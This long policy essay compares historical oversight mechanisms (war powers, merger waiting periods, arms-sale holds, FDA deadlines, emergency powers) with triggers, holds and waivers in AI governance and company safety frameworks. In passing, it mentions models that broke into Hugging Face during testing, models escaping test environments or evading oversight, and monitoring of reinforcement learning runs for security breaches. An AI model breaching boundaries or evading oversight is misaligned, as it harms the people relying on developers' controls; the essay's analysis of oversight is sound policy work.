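The limit could shorten a war even if the president avoided formally triggering it. American troops landed in Grenada in October 1983, and both houses of Congress voted to declare that the 60 days had started, though they never agreed on a final bill. The White House replied that a declaration was unnecessary because the combat troops would be out in time. They had all left by December 15, the 51st day after the landing. But Grenada is small and the fighting ended quickly, so they might have left by then even without the limit.

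David Auerswald and Peter Cowhey, in *Ballotbox Diplomacy* (1997), compared American uses of force before and after the War Powers Resolution of 1973 and concluded that it had led presidents to keep operations shorter. They argued that the resolution strengthened Congress's bargaining position by changing what happened if Congress did nothing. Before 1973 an operation continued, and afterwards it was at least supposed to end. But the country had also just lost a war in Vietnam and abolished the draft, so the comparison can't easily separate the effect of the statute from the effect of a public that had turned against long wars.

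William Howell and Jon Pevehouse studied opposition in Congress rather than the law. Their *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (2005) counted American uses of force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. It found that presidents ordered major operations less often when their own party was weak in Congress, but it found no effect for minor operations. Douglas Kriner's *After the Rubicon* (2010) studied operations already under way and found that hearings, critical bills and public attacks by members made it politically harder to continue and tended to shorten the fighting. However, members may criticize most loudly the wars that are going badly, and those wars might have ended early anyway. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it.

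Patrick Hulme argues in *War and Responsibility* that presidents want a formal congressional vote before a large war because they don't want to take all the blame if they lose it. Consistent with this, Congress voted before the main escalation in Vietnam and before the wars of 1991, 2001 and 2003.

The evidence is therefore better for the influence of a hostile Congress than for that of the 60-day limit. It also suggests that a weak trigger does most harm in smaller operations. Large operations attract political attention with or without a deadline. Howell and Pevehouse found no sign that Congress influenced the smaller ones, which are also the ones lawyers have found easiest to define as something other than hostilities.

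### Choosing facts that are costly to avoid

A robust trigger would be a fact that people can observe without settling a legal argument. The danger pay of 1987 would have worked well if Congress had written that the limit starts when the Pentagon grants such pay for an operation. An administration could still avoid the limit by refusing the pay, but it would have to explain to sailors in mined waters why they were not in danger, which is much harder than redefining "hostilities."

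Separate episodes of fighting should also count together. After a first strike, the president might have 60 days, and any further strike on the same opponent within a year would need a vote, even after weeks of quiet. This rule would have covered the repeated strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. It would need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, and lawyers would argue about whether two militias were the same opponent, though that is a narrower question than what counts as a war.

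Someone other than the insider has to settle any remaining dispute about whether the limit has started. Congress found this hard to arrange because a legally binding declaration needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In the case of Lebanon, it got the signature by authorizing troops to stay for 18 months. A company's board faces no such constitutional obstacle and can let an outside evaluator decide whether a limit has started. It can do so before anyone knows which model the rule will first apply to.

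Attaching a deadline to a report can also discourage reporting. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the 60-day limit has made presidents reluctant to report under section 4(a)(1), and Congress reluctant to insist that they do. Presidents sent 167 reports that avoided that provision, so they evidently didn't mind reporting itself. In 2023 Congress added a separate duty to report any incident in which American forces take part in an attack or hostilities, "whether in an offensive or defensive capacity". That wording rules out the argument from defense for the new reports, but the 60-day limit in section 5(b) still depends on section 4(a)(1). A procedure can use a low, factual threshold to require reports and a higher one to stop the action, provided whoever judges the second receives the information from the first.

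### Counting computing power

The most common trigger for AI rules is the amount of computing power used to train a model, a number that developers know roughly in advance. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning possible harm on a large scale.

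A fixed computing threshold is hard to dispute, but it can become outdated. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 operations. California's threshold would miss those models even if Anthropic had never tried to avoid it. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. Either way, someone has to keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient, or the law will gradually cover fewer of the models that matter.

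In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, *pretraining loss*. It records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and it falls as models improve. Each company would commit not to cross a given level on this and other measurements until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures what the computing power achieved rather than how much was used. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within a loss limit while its models became far more capable.

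Another option is to record everything a company's chips do, including internal use. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company keep a database of all its computing jobs, listing the hours of chip time for each and whether it was research, internal use or service to customers. They concede that their basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under heavy pressure to exploit it, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The weak point is again a definition, because somebody has to decide which research makes models more capable.

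### Judging what a model can do

Capability thresholds are closer to what overseers care about, but they leave more room for dispute. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's *safety framework*, its published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the framework's standard.

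The Critical level for self-improvement shows how hard it is to write a test that is both early and factual. A model can reach this level by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anyone with access to the company's records could check this, but only after several months of very fast progress. A model can also reach the level by becoming a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which could give an earlier warning, but only if someone is willing to say that the description fits.

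In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. For that level, OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against a *misaligned* model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy in the column describing the risk, but not in the column listing the safeguards. OpenAI's reading may have been sincere. Like Koh's reading on Libya, it came from the organization bound by the rule and narrowed the trigger with a condition that the rule doesn't clearly contain.

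Astra is a better case for OpenAI. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on August 7, 2026, that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of hacking ability. Under that standard, doubt is enough to start the process, and insiders gain nothing by leaving the evidence unclear. If presidents had had to treat hostilities as under way whenever they couldn't rule them out, most of the arguments of the past fifty years would have failed.

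The trigger led OpenAI to change what it did, but the company decided what the trigger required, and its response was less strict than the framework's text. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the company designated Astra as Critical without making that update, which left no published Critical safeguards for Astra to meet. OpenAI paused much of its training while it wrote new requirements, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

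Outside judges are starting to appear, but they can't always publish their evidence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions on risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. That arrangement would be enough for starting a time limit, which needs a trustworthy yes or no more than published proof, but it would be a poor basis for public debate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a later plan to go further and embed evaluators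 from several organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

### What counts as deployment in OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California and EU law. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the older framework was still "the foundation" of its approach. The two frameworks use different criteria to determine which models they cover.

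| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Models that meet the legal definitions in California or the EU |
| Internal use | Includes significant agents that only staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier | "In some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight |
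| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks, all weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework a watered-down version of an older company document. That is fair on internal use but not on harm, because the newer framework covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters. The gap on internal use still matters because California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, while the broader coverage of internal systems is in the document the company wrote for itself.

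OpenAI was still testing the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and neither framework clearly covered them. The Preparedness Framework lets the company apply its rules to a model during development, but only if the company's own forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. Doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. Management appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The board's safety committee can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

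The rules OpenAI adopted after the break-in have a much better trigger. According to OpenAI, automated monitoring now has to cover every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest release at the time, uses tools. An engineer can tell in a second whether a model is using tools, and the rule applies whether or not anyone calls the run a deployment. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. OpenAI employees still answer the alarm, but they no longer have to decide whether the event is important enough to start the time limit.

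### Small updates that add up

AI companies update their models constantly, and for good reasons, but small updates can add up to a large change without triggering a review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates only when they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If a model was below the High level, versions that OpenAI derives from it ordinarily need no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a big jump. Suppose a rule requires a new review after a 25% improvement on some test. Six updates of 4% each would leave the model about 27% better than when it was last reviewed, though no single update would have come close to 25%.

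The solution is to measure from the last review rather than the last version. Anthropic wrote such a rule into its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It required a full assessment once a model had advanced by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in training computing power, or once six months' worth of smaller improvements had accumulated, whichever came first. OpenAI's newer framework also has a six-month check on whether the company should update its published report on a model, based on changes in capability since the last update. But OpenAI can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI releases models so often that this exception will frequently apply, and the model people are already using could keep changing without an updated report.

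## Holding a release until review is finished

Under the War Powers Resolution, the bombing can continue during the 60 days. A hold puts the review first, so the residents get their fourteen days before the tree can be cut down. But everyone has to wait, including managers whose trees really are rotten. A hold therefore has to prevent enough harm in a few bad cases to justify the delay in all the others.

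### Mergers before and after 1976

The United States has tried reviewing company mergers both before and after they take effect. In 1957 El Paso Natural Gas, the only company then piping gas into California from other states, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had been trying to enter the same market. The Justice Department sued that summer. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled the purchase illegal and told a lower court to order a breakup "without delay", but El Paso didn't give up the pipeline until 1974. It had kept a competitor out of California for about 17 years and profited throughout the litigation.

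Companies had no general duty to tell the government about a merger beforehand, and officials sometimes learned of one from the newspaper. By the time a court ruled, the merged company had often combined its staff and closed duplicate plants, which left no second company to restore. In *The Antimerger Law: Pyrrhic Victories?* (1969), the economist Kenneth Elzinga examined early cases that the government had won and concluded that most of the remedies had failed to bring back an independent competitor.

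The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made large mergers wait:

1. Both companies file documents with the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then usually wait 30 days before combining.
2. If neither agency objects, the companies can merge when the period ends, or sooner if the agencies release them early.
3. If an agency is worried, it can demand more documents. The companies then usually wait until 30 days after they have supplied them.
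4. To stop the merger, the agency has to persuade a judge. If it doesn't sue, the companies can go ahead.

The third step did the most to change the companies' incentives. El Paso gained from delay, but under the 1976 law a company that is slow to hand over documents only postpones its own merger. Companies that combine before the waiting period ends pay a penalty for each day of the violation. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay a record $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over parts of the target's business during that period.

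Merger review is a modest burden for most companies. Companies reported 3,152 mergers in fiscal year 2022, and the antitrust agencies demanded more documents for 47 of them. Most of the other companies waited a month or less, and many would have needed that time anyway to arrange financing.

Most fights over large mergers now take place before the companies combine, but that shows only that companies obey the timetable. Better evidence on whether the hold matters comes from 2001, when Congress raised the reporting threshold for mergers from $15 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), Thomas Wollmann compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones. Investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, while investigations of larger ones continued much as before. The exemption did not change which mergers were illegal, and the agencies could still have sued afterwards,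 but they rarely did. Companies seem to have noticed, since mergers between direct competitors became more common in the exempt range.

Even this hold depends on reviewers finishing in time. In 2021, during a surge of filings, the Federal Trade Commission began sending letters to companies whose 30 days were ending before it had finished its review. The letters warned that the investigation was still open and that the companies would be merging at their own risk. If they went ahead, the government would be challenging a merger that had already closed, as it had with El Paso, though this time it would have the documents.

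### Arms sales and the emergency waiver

Congress has a similar hold on foreign arms sales but has used it much less successfully. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress of a large government-to-government sale 30 days before making a formal offer, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other close allies. Congress can stop the sale with a *joint resolution*, which both houses must pass and the president can veto. A president who wants to sell the weapons will veto it, so in practice opponents need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

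Congress has never blocked an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. Although the sale went ahead, holding it for review kept Saudi Arabia from getting the Stingers.

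An informal hold has often been stronger. By custom, the State Department shows a proposed sale to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees before the official review period starts, and if one of them objects, it waits until the objection is withdrawn. Senator Bob Menendez used this custom for years to block the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. The administration formally notified Congress of that sale in January 2024, within days of Turkey approving Sweden's entry to NATO, which several senators had demanded. This default favors the overseer, but no law requires the State Department to wait. In February 2025 the department went ahead with a large sale to Israel although Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, still objected.

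The law also lets a president skip the official hold by certifying that an emergency requires the sale. This certification applies to particular sales and is separate from declaring a national emergency.

| Date | Buyers | Approximate value | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates, Jordan | $8.1 billion, in 22 sales | Threats from Iran |
| April 2022 | Ukraine | $165 million | Russia's invasion |
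| December 2023 | Israel | $250 million, in two sales | War in Gaza |
| March 2025 | Israel | $3 billion | Israel's defense needs |
| March 2026 | Israel, then Gulf states | Billions of dollars | War with Iran |

The ammunition for Ukraine is easy to defend, because the army was firing it faster than anyone could supply it. The 2019 waiver is much harder to defend, because Menendez had been holding up some of the sales it covered since the previous year, and officials had discussed the waiver for weeks before they declared an emergency. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, Donald Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. The State Department's inspector general later found that the certification had met the law's requirements. But the law doesn't define an emergency, and the inspector general did not assess whether there had been one.

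The 2025 waiver skipped a 15-day hold on armored bulldozers that the Pentagon expected to start delivering in 2027, so it could hardly have made much difference to the delivery. A better waiver rule would require the president to show that the buyer would receive or use the goods before the hold ended. Most of the 2019 package would probably have failed this test, since few of those weapons had arrived months later. An AI company could face the same test if it asked to skip a review because hospitals needed a model's help against hackers. It would have to name the hospitals and give them access that week.

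### When agencies excuse themselves

In both of those systems, someone outside the organization is at least told about the waiver. American agencies can waive public review of their regulations themselves. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before making it final, but the agency can skip these steps for *good cause*, when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

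The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that, from 2003 to 2010, agencies published about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without first proposing them for public comment. In its sample, agencies cited good cause for 77% of the major rules that skipped this step. This suggests that they used the good cause exception for roughly a quarter of all major rules.

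Many of these uses were harmless, since the exception also covers minor corrections, and Congress sometimes sets deadlines that leave no time for comments. Agencies often invited comments after a rule had taken effect, but the auditors found that they did not always respond. Comments also carry less weight at that stage than on a draft, because companies have already paid to comply.

Courts can strike down a rule if the agency had a poor reason for skipping public comment. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency claimed good cause to skip it for a rule that let Navistar, a truck maker, pay penalties and keep selling engines that exceeded pollution limits. Navistar had bet on a technology that wasn't ready in time, and competitors who had met the limits sued. The court struck down the rule about five months after it was issued, writing that its purpose was to rescue a manufacturer from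 "the folly of its own choices". Reviewers should likewise give little weight to urgency that an applicant created, such as when a company promises customers a launch date and then argues that they are waiting.

Litigation is slow, though, and courts never review most rules. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception when repealing regulations they considered unlawful, which would let an agency skip public comment on the basis of its own legal opinion.

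### What a deadline does to the reviewer

Reviewers with no deadline can hold a product indefinitely, and the delay harms people who need it. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration often took more than two years to decide on a new drug. Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid fees so the agency could hire more staff, and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions, initially six months for urgent drugs and twelve for others. Decisions became much faster, which greatly benefited patients.

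Daniel Carpenter and colleagues asked whether the targets also made reviewers rush. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they found that approvals clustered in the last two months before a deadline. They compared the drugs approved in those months with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
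|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because these events are rare, so the true effect on withdrawals could be small or very large. FDA officials replied in the same journal that the researchers had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own data showed no significant difference. Carpenter's team corrected its data and stood by the conclusion. In 2012 he and other coauthors published a larger study that again found more safety problems after last-minute approvals. Difficult applications may also take longest and be riskier whenever the agency decides, but this would not explain why decisions bunch up at a date that Congress and the industry chose.

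The finding is probably right in direction, but the size of the effect is unknown. It is more worrying because the FDA's deadline is soft, in that the drug stays off the market if the agency misses it. Under the merger law, the companies can go ahead once the deadline passes, which puts a reviewer who isn't ready in a much worse position.

### How 90 days became 30

A draft executive order of May 2026 would have invited AI developers to give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had already invited executives to the signing when Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, lobbied against the order overnight. Trump canceled the event, saying he didn't want a "blocker"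 in the way of America's lead over China.

He signed a revised version on June 2 that reduced the 90 days to 30. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with "other trusted partners". The government could therefore see a model well before the public does. But there is no minimum period, so a developer could comply by providing access for one afternoon.

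The May draft and the final order both say they do not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. This clause only stops officials from using the order's section on frontier models to create a licensing system. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on those powers for its export controls on Anthropic.

If a Chinese developer is three months behind, a 90-day wait before every American release could erase most of the advantage that American users have. The wait would have less effect on the research lead, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. The harm from waiting also depends on what the model is for. Delaying a customer-service tool helps China very little, and the government could use a strong security model from the first day of the review. Competition with China is therefore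 a reason to keep the hold short and give defenders early access. It is not a reason to make the hold voluntary, because a developer who opts out of a 30-day hold gains only those 30 days against China.

Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction". Thierer's description proved more accurate over the following month.

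### Two holds without a rulebook

As OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 in June, Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved the model". Sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned against a public release without that approval. The government then vetted the customers one by one, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* put their number at about 20.

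The tests took place at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. When the hold ended in July, a White House official denied that the government had cleared anything. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

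That was formally true, but OpenAI had waited. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. If those changes were substantial, the review altered the product as well as its release date. But Altman didn't list the changes and had good reasons to be polite about the officials, so the delay is better evidence that the review had an effect.

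For Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the review came after release, and the government had to stretch export law to act at all. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count as exporting it. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. The department claimed the power anyway, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the department's directive before it was issued. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no such review was necessary.

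The department relaxed the controls in stages. In a letter of June 26, it let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again and noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", in the words of Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls ended on June 30. So by intervening late, the government gained a say in future releases that it could have asked for in May.

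The hold on GPT-5.6 was clearly the better of the two for everyone involved, but it had no published criteria or end date, and OpenAI had nobody to appeal to. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* warned that without broader rules, the government might have to rely on private, one-off orders that leave the industry and the public uninformed. Such orders also make favoritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic when the directive arrived, and some people suspected that the company was being singled out. If officials had had a written standard, they could have cited it in response.

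### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

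Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on its contents. The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer doesn't publish, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Developers keep the model in a secure environment during the 30 days, log everyone who uses it, and limit their own employees' access. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

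The limit on employees is the most promising part because it would also slow internal use. However, a company that has used a model internally for three months before offering it for review gives up very little. Asking for nearly finished models makes such early use more likely and means the review begins after customers have started making plans.

Excluding open models is harder to justify, because a hold is most useful before a release that nobody can undo. Defenders would probably say that an American hold can't stop Chinese developers from publishing their models, and that closed models are currently more capable. Those are reasonable grounds for exempting a typical open model, but not for exempting an American company that decided to publish the weights of the world's strongest model.

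Astra was the framework's first prominent test. Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed the model and called the review a "productive process". He noted that the review was voluntary, then told Axios, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). This shows that a leading company took part, but not that the review constrained anything. Altman mentioned no resulting change, and OpenAI had already delayed Astra under its own rules.

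More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the administration had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. CBS News reported on September 10 that the document was still secret. There are good reasons to classify a test that shows how well a model can break into a power grid. There seems to be much less reason to hide how long a review lasts, who conducts it, or what happens if the reviewers find a problem.

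### The bills in Congress

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bill to create an office for compulsory review of frontier models before deployment. Senator Hassan's office compared the proposed body to the committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. The bill died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with a bill that would send models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a developer that skipped the program would owe $1 million for each day its model was in use. The Senate referred the bill to a committee on September 29, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action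 since. The fine may be too small, because a company that loses $2 million for each day of delay would save money by releasing the model and paying it.

By September 2026 attention had moved to a bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were still negotiating. Sources told Gold that no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). IAPP reported that OpenAI was by then lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. Later that month companies signed the voluntary White House Accord.

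A compulsory review can still be weak if, as in merger law, the default is to let the release proceed once the deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) assessed a plan under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block one, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. Merger agencies can go to court when they run out of time. An evaluator with a fixed deadline and no such power would face all the pressures Carpenter found at the FDA, with worse consequences for being late.

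### If a rival releases first

A company can also write the waiver into its own safety framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

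Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, which allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally when its safeguards fell short. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it led in AI and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A rival's progress, previously grounds for an exception, therefore helps determine whether the commitment applies at all. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer 2025 framework, the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

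These clauses rest on the familiar argument that holding back a model protects few people once a competitor offers the same ability. This argument applies only to dangers that both models share. If OpenAI's model tends to break out of its test environment, a competitor's careless release does not make that tendency less dangerous.

OpenAI's condition about staying ahead of the rival prevents a spiral in which companies keep relaxing their safeguards in response to each other. If two companies both adopt it, the more careful one can relax until it is only slightly more careful than the other, but the less careful one can't relax in response because it is already behind. However, the condition lets the least careful company in the industry set the minimum for everyone else. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions are met. An outside evaluator could confirm the first condition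 quickly, since anyone can test a model that a rival has released.

### How long a hold should last

An example with invented figures illustrates these disputes about length. Suppose a finished model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that would cause $5 billion of harm after release. The expected harm from releasing it immediately is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million.

If the flaw exists, reviewers find it by day t with probability 1 − exp(−t/20), which is 39% by day 10, 63% by day 20 and 78% by day 30. The company then fixes it at no extra cost. Each day of delay costs $2 million. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of a hold lasting t days is

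100 × exp(−t/20) + 2t

The first term is the harm that the review would still miss, and the second is the cost of waiting.

| Hold | Expected harm remaining | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 18 days | $41 million | $36 million | $77 million |
| 30 days | $22 million | $60 million | $82 million |
| 90 days | $1 million | $180 million | $181 million |

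At the start, each extra day of review removes about $5 million of expected harm. This benefit shrinks as reviewers find the easier flaws, and the hold should end when the benefit falls to $2 million, which is what each day of delay costs. That happens when 5 × exp(−t/20) = 2, where t is the number of days, so the best hold is 20 × ln(2.5), or about 18 days. With these figures, a 90-day hold would be considerably worse than none, so the people who objected to the May draft could have been right about the length of the hold.

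If the company could undo half the harm after release by withdrawing the model, a hold would prevent only half as much harm, and its best length would drop from 18 days to about 4.5. This might be true of a hosted model, but the best hold for a model with published weights would still be 18 days. If a rival's release meant that four-fifths of the harm would happen anyway, the first day of review would prevent only $1 million of harm and cost $2 million, so there should be no hold.

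Making reviewers faster helps more than making reviews longer. If the reviewers worked twice as fast, the best hold would shorten only slightly, to 16 days, but the chance of missing the flaw would fall from 40% to 20% and the total cost from $77 million to $52 million. Money spent on testers at CAISI would therefore benefit the companies too.

The best length for the hold depends heavily on the cost of delay. It is 32 days if delay costs $1 million a day, 10 days at $3 million, and zero at $5 million. If the insiders can persuade everyone that a day of delay costs $5 million, overseers who follow the calculation will not review the model at all.

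In the formula, halving the chance of a flaw has the same effect as doubling the cost of delay. Outside testers can argue about the chance of a flaw, which everyone knows is a guess. The cost of delay, however, looks precise and comes from the company's sales forecasts and contracts, which outsiders usually can't see.

A company's estimate of what it would lose during a hold is often the wrong number for an overseer to use. If a customer buys from a competitor during the hold, the company loses a sale, but the customer still gets a model and the public loses very little. An overseer should count what users lose by waiting and ignore most of what one company loses to another. For an ordinary upgrade, users' losses could be a small fraction of the company's estimate. They could also exceed it if the model fixes security holes that nothing else can find.

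Overseers can make the estimated cost of delay harder to inflate by agreeing on a method for calculating it before anyone has set a launch date, and by having someone outside the company check it. They can also look at whether the company has postponed launches before. If it has waited a week to polish a product or get more chips, it has shown that it can tolerate a week's delay. The company that wants to release the model usually supplies the estimate, so without such checks it largely decides how long the hold lasts.

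## Deciding who declares an emergency and what ends it

Insiders who lose the argument over how long a hold should last can still claim there is no time for one. U.S. presidents have skipped the hold on arms sales this way. Overseers who accept every such claim make the hold useless, but rejecting them all will sometimes do real harm. Most governments have rules about who may declare an emergency and how it ends, and the rules about how it ends have usually mattered more.

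### Why overseers might defer

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788) that good government needs "energy in the executive". He thought one person could act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", while a group argues, leaks information and waits for absent members. A century earlier, John Locke had called legislatures "too numerous" and "too slow" for a crisis, in passages quoted in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Hamilton also thought a single executive was easier to hold responsible, because the public would know whom to blame.

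The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave the modern version of this case in *Terror in the Balance* (2007):

1. Security and liberty trade off against each other, and a serious threat shifts the best balance toward security.
2. The executive can find the new balance fastest, because it has the information and can act on it at once.
3. Judges and legislators know less, move more slowly and are no less likely to panic, so their review adds delay without removing many mistakes.
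4. Governments don't systematically keep emergency powers after the danger passes, so deferring now doesn't mean deferring forever.

Posner and Vermeule argue that overseers do no better than presidents in a crisis, without claiming that presidents are wise. A chief executive could make the same argument about a board of part-time directors.

The second step is weaker than it looks. Insiders know more partly because they decide what to share, which is a reason to brief the overseers rather than ignore them. Stephen Holmes, in *In Case of Emergency* (2009), also disputed that rules slow people down in an emergency. Emergency-room staff follow strict protocols when a patient may be dying, because people under pressure make predictable mistakes, such as giving someone the wrong type of blood.

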